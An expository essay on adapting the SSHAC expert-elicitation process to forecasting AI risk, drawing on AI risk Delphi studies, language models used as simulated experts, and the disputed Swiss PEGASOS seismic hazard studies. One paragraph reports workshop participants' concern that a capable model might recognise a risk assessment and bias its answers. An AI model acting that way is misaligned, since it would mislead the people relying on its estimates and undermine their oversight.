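Even a panel of this size may not represent the field. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The 95 percent interval around the 21.5 percent figure, which runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes only how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Surveying four times as many experts who disagreed just as much would make the interval about half as wide without adding any knowledge about AI. The range in a SSHAC study covers the defensible answers, so adding experts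 with the same views wouldn't narrow it.

Survey respondents disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The paper suggests that adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work on a question together, might settle disputes that the Delphi method can only expose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a precedent with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. This collaboration is probably the closest AI equivalent of SSHAC's workshop for rival models, though its question was much vaguer than whether AI will break into a defended network by 2028.

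#### Why the studies are so small

The researchers' main explanation is that suitable experts are scarce and the work is tiring. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. Its designers spread the rounds over a longer period to prevent fatigue, and they don't ask about probabilities already above 85 percent without AI. The Delphi researchers kept their 24 categories broad because dividing them further would have given the experts too much to do.

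The shortage also limits how the models handle links between parameters. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a risk modeler explains that the models treat all parameters as independent because describing the links would mean asking the experts for still more numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that five parameters have ten possible pairs and ten parameters have 45. But independence is hard to defend, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and more people might attempt attacks if they saw others succeeding.

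The 22 experts at the workshop behind that report had deeper doubts about elicitation. The report describes elicitation as partly a way to compensate for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs. Relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into experts' judgments without reducing it. Some participants also questioned whether detailed models are worth building when the data are so poor, since the detail can make a result look more accurate than it is. Several of the report's authors work at SaferAI, so these criticisms come partly from people who use the method.

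These doubts also apply to a SSHAC study of AI. A better-run workshop can't make up for missing data on how criminals behave, but it can show which data to collect before the experts give their final answers.

### Language models in place of experts

One response to the shortage of experts is to simulate them. For the cyber models, SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked it for estimates in each role. On the ransomware attack, its probabilities were close to the human panel's, but its estimates for quantities were often lower, which lowered its estimate of total risk. Its estimates also included less uncertainty than the panel's. One human expert checked all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

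Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models for every role in a Delphi study, including the mediator who summarizes the arguments between rounds. They tested the method on quantities that had already been measured, because the true values of the risks are unknown. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others.

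The panels did well, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, since two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and true scores on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The models had evidently been using what they knew about the agents, not just finding patterns in the numbers.

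They also repeated three human studies: the malware pilot, the ransomware study and a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 13. On ransomware, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but less so for the number of attackers and attempts. On the ice sheets, the models' median for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300 under strong warming, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

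#### What the tests leave open

Filling a gap in a table of known scores is much easier than forecasting a threshold. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the agent whose score was hidden had beaten every agent whose score they could see. Panels forecasting a threshold that no AI has crossed must always predict performance better than any they have seen. The benchmark test also used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether discussion between rounds improves accuracy.

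Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree with each other. Groups A and B were nearly 17 points apart on average, so at least one group was far from the correct values, and GPT-5.1 may have resembled that one. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can prove the estimates right, because nobody can observe the quantities being estimated.

The simulated experts also estimated their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is a more serious fault than a few points of error in the best guess, because a SSHAC study depends heavily on accurate ranges.

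Five personas also do not amount to five experts. On the ransomware questions, different personas using the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The choice of model can also change the direction of the result, so a sponsor could get a more convenient answer by switching models. At high levels of capability, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the human experts of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attempts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generally given lower estimates for quantities in SaferAI's study.

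Newer models may do better, though top AI forecasters misjudged AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 just as the human ones did.

Participants in the 2026 workshop were interested in simulated experts, but their report lists several objections. A model's estimates reflect its training data, and using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems is somewhat circular. A more capable model might recognize that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if the models are equally accurate.

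There is also a conflict of interest. A rule that keeps a developer's employees off the integration team would make little sense if the team could include the developer's own model. A language model also can't take responsibility for a forecast as a team member does when the peer review panel asks for a justification.

The best use for language models in a SSHAC study of AI risk might be to test draft questions before human experts see them. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30 percent of victims pay, and that those who pay give $550,000. One question asked how much a victim pays when they do pay. In both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers, instead of $550,000. The researchers found the misunderstanding by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came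 within 6 percent of the human median.

### The five SSHAC features

None of these studies set out to follow SSHAC, so it would be unfair to judge a two-hour pilot as a failed hazard study. But comparing them with SSHAC can help a sponsor see what it would have to add.

| SSHAC feature | Murray and colleagues, malware pilot | Murray and colleagues, ransomware | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Lorenz and Fritz |
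|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined roles | Partly: moderated groups, but no separate proponents or evaluators | Partly: experts, facilitators and reviewers, but no separate proponents | Partly: a research team and a panel | Partly: simulated panelists and a mediator |
| Objective evaluation of all data and models | No: five tasks from one benchmark | Partly: 24 benchmarks considered, two used | Partly: experts compared written reasons | No: panelists used the evidence supplied |
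| Models that express the best estimate and uncertainty | Partly: one curve with an interval | Mostly: a full distribution, but from one model of the attack | Partly: averaged probabilities, with no model behind them | Partly: good estimates, but ranges too narrow |
| Documentation that allows others to reproduce the result | Mostly: individual estimates and reasons | Mostly: parameters and reasons | Mostly: public data | Mostly: prompts and test data |
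| Independent peer review panel throughout | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The studies come closest to meeting SSHAC's requirements in their documentation. Anyone can look up what the pilot's experts answered and why, which is more than Livermore's anonymous questionnaires allowed. But these records explain only individual opinions. SSHAC also requires the team to justify how it combined them, whereas the studies mostly rely on a formula.

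In the ransomware study, for example, the simulation picks each of the nine experts equally often. Nobody had to argue that these nine people, out of the 43 approached, represent the range of defensible views in the right proportions. The researchers also built the attack model themselves, and the experts supplied numbers for it. If an expert thought the model had the wrong structure, perhaps because defenders would adapt during the attack, there was no branch for that view. An integration team would have had to consider such alternatives and defend the weight it gave each one.

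Many of the workshop participants instead wanted several groups to build separate models, and they saw the variety as an advantage. If the models disagree about the size of a risk but agree about which safeguard reduces it most, a developer can still choose a safeguard. But a developer deciding when to start building one needs a single probability. The report mentions that weather forecasters weight their models by past accuracy. AI risk modelers can't do this yet because their models have hardly any track record, so for now someone has to set the weights by judgment and take responsibility for them.

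Outside experts checked parts of the work. One of Cybench's creators reviewed the task descriptions for the pilot, and six experts tested the Delphi study's severity scale in advance. The researchers then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels. The bank that funded the study also reviewed its design, but as the funder it was not an independent panel.

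SaferAI tested one of its reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it had asked the reviewer to check, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that a specialist can spot wrong numbers in a finished model, but not that the specialist would notice a missing one. An AI team could test its own checkers in the same way.

Having reviewers from the start would be the easiest feature to add, since the smallest SSHAC study needs only two. In the pilot, the experts had to ask during the workshop how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Two reviewers reading the question a month earlier could have raised these points in time for it to be rewritten.

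## The Swiss nuclear studies that were disputed and rejected

Switzerland has carried out two Level 4 SSHAC studies of the same four nuclear sites. A risk analyst at one of the plants disputed the first in a scientific journal. The nuclear regulator followed the work on the second for years, then rejected its results. Both sides of the second dispute left dated records that show when each problem came up and how the other side responded.

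### PEGASOS

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, HSK (now ENSI), told plant operators to reassess the plants' earthquake hazard. The existing analyses were based on work from the mid-1970s, and the plants' own risk studies had confirmed that earthquakes could account for much of the total risk. The operators commissioned the PEGASOS study, which ran from 2000 to 2004.

HSK's *Neubestimmung der Erdbebengefährdung an den Kernkraftwerkstandorten in der Schweiz* (2007), written in German, describes how the study worked. Twenty-one experts from seven European countries assessed the sources of earthquakes, how shaking weakens with distance, and the effect of the ground under each plant. Four groups each built a model of the sources. Facilitators interviewed the experts and asked for the prevailing views in the field as well as their own. Each topic had five workshops, and a separate team combined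 the models into hazard curves. Five reviewers working for HSK watched the workshops but could comment only afterwards, to the facilitators and project managers.

PEGASOS gave higher median frequencies than the older analyses for shaking above 0.1 g, especially for very strong shaking. HSK attributed the increase to a fuller treatment of uncertainty. It concluded that PEGASOS had met the Level 4 requirements and was the best available basis for decisions, but that the range of results was rather wide.

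In June 2005 HSK adopted the PEGASOS curves with every acceleration reduced by 20 percent. At the Leibstadt plant, the mean peak acceleration with an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000 rose from 0.21 g to 0.31 g. Without the reduction it would have been about 0.39 g. HSK explained that further work would probably narrow the range and so lower the mean, and that experts were still debating the study. But a mean should already allow for what later work might find, so by expecting it to fall, HSK was in effect judging the experts' ranges too wide. It corrected for this with one round number after the study had ended.

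### Klügel's criticisms and the reply

Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, argued that PEGASOS had probably overestimated the hazard. Klügel worked at Gösgen, one of the four plants, according to the affiliation listed in the 2005 workshop talk *Case Studies in Switzerland*. A higher hazard estimate could force a plant to pay for upgrades.

*Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005), a reply by ten scientists, rejected both Klügel's reasoning and his tests. At least four of the ten had worked on PEGASOS. Abrahamson, Coppersmith and Toro co-wrote its final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004), and Bommer was one of its ground-motion experts, according to the online edition of swissnuclear's *PEGASOS Project Report Vol. 5* (2024). Klügel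 answered in the same issue of the journal, in *Reply to the comment on J.U. Klügel's* (2005). Most readers couldn't check either side, because the full PEGASOS report did not become available until November 2006.

#### Accumulated uncertainty

Klügel argued that logic trees, combined with the SSHAC procedures, allow an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties" that inflates the hazard in regions with few earthquakes. Musson and colleagues called his arguments about uncertainty misconceived. They were right that a wide uncertainty range is not in itself a mistake, since scarce data should produce one.

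But Klügel was partly right about PEGASOS. HSK's reviewers found that the ground-motion and soil experts had assessed their uncertainties separately and may have overestimated them where the two topics overlapped. Suppose an earthquake's median shaking at a site is 0.1 g, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural log units that already includes 0.3 from differences in soil. The chance of exceeding 0.4 g is then 1.0 percent. If the soil experts add their 0.3 again, the standard deviation becomes 0.67 and the chance rises to 1.9 percent. The next Swiss study removed this double counting, and two people who had signed the reply to Klügel later listed that among its improvements.

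#### Combining the experts

If each expert's range in a Level 4 study already covers the disagreement in the whole field, adding the differences between experts could make the final range too wide. HSK reports that the experts' results in PEGASOS differed little compared with the uncertainty each expressed, so the effect there was probably small. Most of the width came from the ground-motion models, because Switzerland had no recordings of moderate or strong earthquakes for choosing between them.

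#### Conflict with observation

Klügel reported that the preliminary results had failed all of a set of benchmark tests. Wang (2005), of the Kentucky Geological Survey, supported the criticism and quoted Klügel's conclusion that the available information on Swiss earthquakes and ground motion could not explain the results. Musson and colleagues replied that the tests were only other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions. If so, the failures showed only that the preliminary results differed from those of other calculations.

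That deals with Klügel's tests but not with the demand for better ones. The reply's lead author, Musson, proposed one with Winter in *Objective assessment of source models for seismic hazard studies*. Their test uses a source model to generate 1,000 artificial earthquake catalogs, then checks whether the real catalog could plausibly be one of them. It rejected a deliberately poor model of Britain with 99.5 percent confidence. The test can check the sources in a hazard study but not the ground motion.

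Later comparisons with Swiss evidence gave Klügel's complaint some support for ground motion but little for the earthquake sources. The regulator found that the rate of large earthquakes in PEGASOS fitted the geological record near Gösgen well. But the leaders of the next study reported that the ground-motion models had overpredicted the shaking recorded in Swiss magnitude-3 earthquakes by a factor of three until the models were adjusted for small earthquakes. Those earthquakes are too small to threaten a plant, but nearly all the earthquakes that Swiss instruments have recorded are weak. Double counting in one study also doesn't show that the SSHAC process always overestimates the hazard in quiet regions.

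### The Refinement Project

In 2008 swissnuclear, the plant operators' industry group, began the PEGASOS Refinement Project to reduce the uncertainty. The operators drilled new boreholes at their sites, and seismologists developed ground-motion models for Swiss conditions. The project held 12 workshops on ground motion and six on the effect of soil.

The earthquake sources received much less attention. Six of the nine improvements that HSK had suggested after PEGASOS concerned the sources or their links with other topics, but the project's plan included little more than replacing the old Swiss earthquake catalog with a new one. The planners expected this to change the hazard very little. The regulator accepted the plan on the understanding that calculations would confirm this expectation.

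The assumption was wrong. The new catalog converted older magnitude measurements differently and lowered those above 4 by 0.1. If b in the Gutenberg–Richter relationship is 1, that shift alone cuts the estimated rate of earthquakes above any given size by about a fifth. Below magnitude 4, the conversion was a curve instead of a straight line, which tended to raise the teams' estimates of b. A higher b matters because the teams extrapolated from small earthquakes to large ones. If a team fixes the rate at magnitude 3 and raises b from 1.0 to 1.1, its estimated rate of magnitude-6.5 earthquakes falls by more than half.

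ENSI (2015) compared the results for the Beznau plant with those of PEGASOS. For an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000, the acceleration had fallen by 12, 12, 22 and 42 percent in the calculations based on the four source teams' models. ENSI attributed most of the decrease to choices about the sources that the experts had not examined thoroughly. In April 2015 it declared the source model "deficient and not acceptable" and therefore rejected the hazard results. It accepted the ground-motion and soil models for new calculations with a different source model.

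In October, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) replied for the operators' side in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, calling the criticisms unfounded. Both had been technical leaders of the project, so they were defending their own work.

| Issue | ENSI's objection | Abrahamson and Coppersmith's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the work on sources | The teams finished in 2011 and first saw their combined earthquake rates in May 2013, with no chance to revise them | The teams discussed the new catalog from 2009 on and saw many hazard calculations before finishing |
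| Largest possible earthquake | For the zone around Leibstadt, the teams' upper limits ranged from magnitude 6.4 to 8.0 | Teams don't have to agree, and PEGASOS had the same problem |
| Magnitude conversion | Few data supported the 0.1 shift | The conversion is part of the catalog, and data support its curved form |
| Rate of large earthquakes | Too low compared with historical and geological evidence | The geological evidence is uncertain, and the teams took it into account |
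| Depth | The model allowed no significant rupture in the top 2 to 3 km | There is no such limit, and depth hardly affects the hazard |
| Uncertainty in the data | The logic tree had no branches for other catalogs or conversions | The new catalog replaced the old one, and the teams allowed for errors in each magnitude |

ENSI's objection about the rate of large earthquakes is the easiest to check. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 struck Basel in 1356, and trenches across a nearby fault show signs of five earthquakes of about magnitude 6.5 in the past 11,500 to 13,200 years. The four teams' combined estimate for the Basel area was one such earthquake every 15,000 years. If that were correct and earthquakes struck at random, the chance of five or more in that period would be about 0.2 percent. Abrahamson and Coppersmith point out that the magnitudes of prehistoric earthquakes are very uncertain.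 If only three of the five were that large, the estimate fits the evidence better, because the chance of three or more is 5 percent. The evidence favors ENSI, but how strongly depends on how the trenches are interpreted.

The project's leaders have the better case on the old catalog. The update corrected errors in the old version, so the old version was not an alternative that needed its own branch. But allowing for errors in individual magnitudes does not fully answer ENSI's complaint about the conversion. If the 0.1 shift is wrong, it is wrong for all the larger earthquakes together, and the tree should have had a branch for that possibility.

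The two sides used different editions of the SSHAC guidance in their dispute over the largest possible earthquake. ENSI's national guideline required the original 1997 version, under which experts represent the views of the informed technical community, so ENSI expected the teams' ranges to overlap more. The project's leaders relied on NRC's later version, under which teams give technically defensible interpretations and are not expected to agree. NRC published that version in April 2012, after the source teams had signed off on their models in autumn 2011. Under either version, a difference of 1.6 magnitude units between the teams' upper limits was a good reason to bring them together again.

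### Whether the regulator objected in time

The project's leaders wrote that ENSI's reviewers had not followed the work continuously and so were unaware of much of what the experts had done. ENSI's records show that it raised its main objection early:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | ENSI questions the assumption that the sources matter little |
| June 2009 | After surprising results on the largest possible earthquakes, ENSI asks the project to decide whether to elicit the source models again |
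| May 2011 | ENSI recommends a new elicitation of the largest possible earthquakes, and the managers refuse to elicit the full models again |
| Autumn 2011 | The source teams sign off on their models |
| May 2013 | The project shows the teams their combined earthquake rates |
| 2014 | ENSI examines the technical details of the source models more closely |

The managers could still have acted in May 2011, when ENSI reported on a workshop held in February 2010. But ENSI had taken 15 months to put its comments in writing. Its detailed criticism of the earthquake rates came only after the project had submitted its final report. ENSI says that some of the project's work took place outside the workshops, where its reviewers couldn't easily follow it.

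The two sides disagree about the number of workshops. ENSI complained that there had been no third workshop on the sources, and Abrahamson and Coppersmith replied that it was held in February 2010. ENSI was not counting the introductory workshop in 2008. It wanted another workshop after the teams had revised their models in 2010 and 2011, but none took place.

ENSI's review process made its warnings easier to miss. ENSI sent the project 396 comments, some of them favorable, and later grouped the unresolved ones under 18 headings. To avoid influencing the experts, its reviewers spoke only to the managers and facilitators, who decided whether and how to raise each point with the experts. The experts who could have changed the source models may therefore never have heard how serious the objections were.

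The deeper fault was that ENSI was both peer reviewer and final judge. NRC's guidance keeps these roles separate, and a peer review panel is not supposed to offer its own technical interpretations. Abrahamson and Coppersmith accused ENSI's reviewers of breaking this rule by proposing other earthquake catalogs and other ways to convert magnitudes. As peer reviewers, they probably did break it, but a regulator has to decide whether it believes the result and may need to consider alternatives to do so. Because ENSI held both roles, the managers could treat its warning as one more reviewer's opinion, even though ENSI would later judge the study. There was also no independent closure letter that either side could cite in its support.

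### The hybrid model

ENSI then replaced the source model with one by the Swiss Seismological Service and kept the project's ground-motion and soil models. According to ENSI's web notice *PEGASOS*, the combination gave a higher hazard than either the Refinement Project or the Service's own model. In May 2016 ENSI ordered the operators to use this combination. They had to update their post-Fukushima safety cases by the end of 2018, their probabilistic safety analyses by mid-2019 and their deterministic analyses by the end of September 2020.

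Combining parts of two models can give a higher result than either model gives alone. Suppose one model has 10 relevant earthquakes every 10,000 years, each with a 12 percent chance of shaking the site beyond some level. The other has 12 earthquakes in the same period, each with a 10 percent chance. In both models, shaking exceeds that level an average of 1.2 times in 10,000 years. Combining the second model's 12 earthquakes with the first model's 12 percent chance gives 1.44.

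This weakens one of the project's main defenses. Abrahamson and Coppersmith had argued that the close match between their results and the Service's showed that ENSI's criticisms hardly affected the hazard. But the hybrid could exceed both only if the Service's source model produced a higher hazard than the project's, and the Service's treatment of ground motion produced a lower one. The two sets of results had matched partly because these differences canceled out.

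The effect was modest at the example site in Renault's *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* (2017). The mean acceleration there with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 rose 10 percent, from 0.269 g in the Refinement Project to 0.297 g in the hybrid. The 95 percent fractile in the project's results was 3.4 times the 5 percent fractile, so the change was small compared with the uncertainty. Renault suggests counting only changes of more than 20 percent as significant.

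The hybrid had its own procedural weakness. ENSI had criticized the project for not checking that the source and ground-motion experts measured earthquake size consistently, and the hybrid made that check even more necessary because it joined models from two separate organizations. ENSI's four-person review team also included someone from ETH Zurich, the technical university where the Seismological Service is based. An independent panel would have avoided the question of bias, although this connection is not evidence of it.

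### How stable the results were

Renault, who was managing director of swissnuclear and had checked the operators' response to ENSI, also compared PEGASOS, the Refinement Project and the Service's 2015 model at one of the four sites. The median hazard was about the same in all three, and the Refinement Project's range was within that of PEGASOS. The mean changed because the upper fractiles came down.

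This is fairly good evidence that the middle of the distribution did not depend much on who did the work. But the three studies were not fully independent. The Refinement Project started from the PEGASOS models, and the Service supplied its earthquake catalog. Renault acknowledges that the Service may also have benefited from the project's work. The median can also stay steady while parts of the model change a lot. Within 50 km of Gösgen, the estimated average time between magnitude-6.5 earthquakes went from about 3,500 years in PEGASOS to about 9,000 in the Refinement Project. The mean was also less stable than the median, which matters to a developer or regulator that bases its decisions on the mean.

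### Precautions for an AI study

In an AI study, different organizations should conduct the peer review and make the final decision. After each workshop, the government office that will rule on the forecast should send the project a short list of problems that would lead it to reject the result, separate from its other comments. The integration teams should see the list themselves and answer each point in writing before the next workshop.

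The sponsor should keep every team under contract until the final calculations are complete, and set aside money and time for reopening finished work. The project plan could require reopening whenever a part that everyone thought unimportant moves the mean forecast by more than, say, five percentage points. New data could easily cause a shift that large. The six-path tree assumed that today's best model has a time horizon of 20 hours. If METR revised its tasks and the same model scored 10 hours, every path would need one more doubling, and the mean crossing probability at 12 months would fall from 32 to 20 percent. The team would need to see both results and add a branch for the uncertainty in the new measurement.

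Before signing off, each team should also check what its choices imply together. The Swiss source teams chose each parameter separately and saw the combined earthquake rates two years too late. An AI team could run its growth model from an earlier starting date and check the probability it gives to milestones that AI has already passed, such as the first success on Zero Energy. If the model gives a very low probability of AI passing a milestone by the date it did, the team should revise the model or explain the mismatch.

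When two teams work on different parts of the forecast, someone should be responsible for the boundary between them. In the proposed study of attacks on defended networks, the AI researchers and the security specialists might both allow for the possibility that good test results don't carry over to real attacks. The two teams should decide in a joint meeting whose model will include this possibility, so that the analyst doesn't count it twice.

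The project plan should specify which edition of the SSHAC guidance applies and what happens if a new one appears. It should also specify who may rebuild the forecast if the regulator rejects one part, and require the peer review panel to check the replacement. The sponsor should publish the full report, apart from confidential evidence, on the same day as the results so that outsiders can judge any dispute.

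A developer may need a figure before the study is finished. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Swiss operators derived a simple, cautious hazard estimate from the Refinement Project's unfinished work, and the regulator accepted it provisionally. At Renault's example site, the estimate was close to the project's final result. An AI study could include a similar interim forecast after the models workshop, labeled as provisional and given an expiry date.

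## Whether the results can be tested

The Swiss dispute was hard to settle partly because neither side could prove the other wrong by measuring the hazard. Since "there is no quantitative test" of whether a team has captured the center, body and range, the NRC relies on the process and the peer review panel. It adds that if such a test existed, nobody would need a SSHAC study.

NRC is right about a test that would reveal the true hazard, since engineers could use its result directly. But a weaker test can show that a distribution is bad without supplying a good one. The Swiss regulator used such a test when it compared the source teams' earthquake rates with the geological record near Basel, and the comparison raised a doubt that years of workshops had not settled.

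The process is also unlikely to catch an error that the whole field shares, because panel members have mostly read the same papers as the integration team. They can check that the team considered every published model, but they can't easily spot a missing model that nobody has thought of. A favorable closure letter is therefore good evidence that the team didn't ignore data or protect a favorite model, but much weaker evidence that the hazard estimate is right.

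### How long a direct test would take

Suppose a study estimates the annual frequency of some level of shaking at 1 in 10,000, but the true frequency is ten times higher. An instrument with a 50-year record at the site would still have a 95 percent chance of recording nothing that strong. If the study were right, the chance would be 99.5 percent, so 50 years without such shaking would barely help distinguish the two frequencies. Overestimates are just as hard to detect. Rejecting a frequency of 1 in 10,000 as too high at 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 years without such shaking. Rejecting 1 in 475, a common standard for ordinary buildings, would take about 1,400.

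Tasan, Beauval and colleagues (2014) call validating a full hazard curve at one site "strictly impossible" because it would take several thousand years of observations, and instrument networks have run for at most about 100 years. Renault, writing from the plant operators' perspective, reports that scientists generally accept this difficulty.

Seismologists can shorten the wait by pooling sites. A hundred instruments running for 50 years provide 5,000 site-years, in which shaking with an annual frequency of 1 in 475 should occur 10 or 11 times. But one large earthquake can shake 30 of those instruments at once, so they aren't 100 independent trials. The total can also match the forecast because an overestimate in one region cancels an underestimate in another. Weak shaking is common enough that forecasts of it can be tested at a single site, but a hazard curve that fits weak shaking can still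 be wrong about the strong shaking that threatens a reactor.

### Large earthquakes where maps showed low hazard

Critics point to disasters in places that hazard maps had marked as fairly safe. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, treat these as a recurring failure of the maps. Stein and Friedrich (2014) give two examples. The 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 100,000 people, occurred on a fault that a 2001 map showed as low hazard. The magnitude-6.3 earthquake in 2011 shook Christchurch, New Zealand, much harder than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* reproduces a comparison of Japan's national map with the earthquakes since 1979 that killed ten or more people, all of which struck areas that the map showed as low hazard.

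The standard defense is that probabilistic maps allow for such events. If the Christchurch shaking had an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, its chance in any given 50 years was 0.5 percent. But among 200 cities far enough apart to count as independent, about one should experience shaking that rare for its location within 50 years. Anyone who looks only at places where disaster has struck will find that city. Stein's *Bad maps or bad luck* asks whether recent disasters reveal limitations of the maps or were rare events that should not count against them.

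A single earthquake is evidence against a low probability, though it can't refute it. If a rival map had put the chance of the Christchurch shaking at 5 percent, the earthquake would multiply the odds favoring the rival over the official map by ten. A few such cases would settle which map was more accurate, provided that someone had chosen the cities in advance.

*Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (Hanks, Beroza and Toda, 2012) defends the Japanese map. The map shows the probability that each place will experience shaking of a certain intensity within 30 years, and the paper argues that critics confuse this with the probability that an earthquake will occur there. Choosing earthquakes by death toll makes the comparison with the map even harder to interpret, because deaths also depend on buildings, population and tsunamis.

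This defense doesn't cover the size of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) reports that official Japanese forecasts had specified a maximum magnitude of 8.0. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, releasing about 32 times as much energy. A stated maximum gives anything larger a probability of zero, so a single larger event refutes it. The error was in the inputs rather than the arithmetic of PSHA, but a logic tree fails in the same way if every branch stops at 8.0.

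### Whether PSHA is science

Castaños and Lomnitz (2002) asked this question in the title of a short paper. Mulargia and colleagues answered it 15 years later by calling on engineers and governments to abandon PSHA. They criticize its record in practice, its assumptions about earthquakes, and its use of probability.

PSHA often treats earthquakes as a Poisson process, in which the chance of an earthquake next year doesn't depend on when the last one happened. But real earthquakes cluster, and in an Italian catalog of 20,547 earthquakes since 1981, the longer a quiet period between bursts has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Analysts often delete aftershocks from their catalogs so that the data better fit the Poisson assumption, although aftershocks can also destroy buildings.

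These errors are real, but they may have little effect on a hazard curve. Average rates add up correctly whether or not earthquakes cluster, so summing over sources still works. Clustering matters when the analyst converts a rate into a probability. Suppose strong shaking occurs once a century on average. The chance of at least one event in 50 years is 39 percent if events are independent, but 22 percent if they always come in pairs. Assuming independence therefore overstates the probability when earthquakes cluster, while deleting aftershocks understates it by lowering the rate. Both errors look small beside the factor of 50 between the fractiles at the Arkansas plant. They wouldn't affect an AI study, since a capability threshold is crossed only once.

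A deeper objection to probability is that nobody has shown that earthquakes have a random mechanism, like that of a die, which would make past frequencies a good guide to future ones. Musson had argued that one could in principle test a hazard estimate by counting how often strong shaking occurred over 100,000 years, and that the next best thing was to simulate those years with the hazard model. Mulargia and colleagues call the simulation circular because it assumes the random process that they dispute. They are right that running a model 100,000 times shows only what the model implies.

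But a probability can also express how confident someone is. Zanetti and colleagues point out that philosophers call such degrees of belief "credences", and that experts' weights in a logic tree are an example. A person can be 30 percent confident of a particular result from a test that has already finished, even though nothing random is left to happen. An AI forecast needs only this kind of probability. However, a single outcome can't show whether a credence of 30 percent was reasonable, so judging it requires a record of many forecasts.

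Mulargia and colleagues also see the use of expert opinion as an admission that PSHA is unscientific, because a scientific result shouldn't depend on who calculates it. A student and a Nobel laureate would get the same force from Newton's law of gravitation. But the owner of a reactor can't wait for a similar law of earthquakes, and Mulargia and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how much shaking a structure should withstand. They want owners, engineers and risk managers to make that decision openly, starting with how vulnerable each building is. In their view, a number from PSHA lets everyone avoid responsibility. Zanetti and colleagues describe a similar "no one's model" problem, in which so many experts contribute that none is responsible for the result. SSHAC makes the integration team responsible for its model, although an owner can still avoid responsibility by deferring to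 the team.

The alternative has a weakness too, because without some estimate of probability it is hard to judge whether strengthening a plant from 0.3 g to 0.6 g is worth the money. The best argument for doing without an estimate comes from a 1989 essay on floods by Klemeš, which Mulargia and colleagues quote. Klemeš thought that decisions based on wrong numbers presented as good estimates would generally be worse than decisions by people who knew that no good estimate was possible. A SSHAC study reduces this danger by publishing the fractiles, but that doesn't help if the decision maker looks only at the mean.

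### Tests against recorded shaking and damage

On November 11, 2019, a magnitude-4.9 earthquake struck Le Teil, in southeastern France. Trevlopoulos, Gehl and colleagues (2024) used it in *Comparing components for seismic risk modelling* to check parts of Europe's 2020 hazard and risk models. The hazard model gave Le Teil a mean peak acceleration of 0.04 g on rock at an annual frequency of 1 in 475. A simulation by other researchers estimated the earthquake's shaking beside the fault at 0.3 to 1.9 g, or 7 to 48 times as much.

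This is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. No instrument recorded the shaking in the town. The nearest was 15 km away and registered 0.045 g. The earthquake began only about 1 km below the surface, and its shaking faded quickly with distance, so very few places experienced the extreme values. The hazard model also allows for shaking above 0.04 g, but less often. Europe has many small towns, so a shallow earthquake will eventually strike one of them, and researchers will then study that town.

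The researchers also compared calculated damage with inspections of 327 buildings. The calculations generally gave lower probabilities for the third and fourth of five damage grades than the inspections did. A companion paper, *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (Trevlopoulos, Gehl and Negulescu, 2024), reports that two computer programs estimated heavy or very heavy structural damage at 0.9 and 1.2 percent of the town's 2,778 buildings, or about 25 and 33 buildings.

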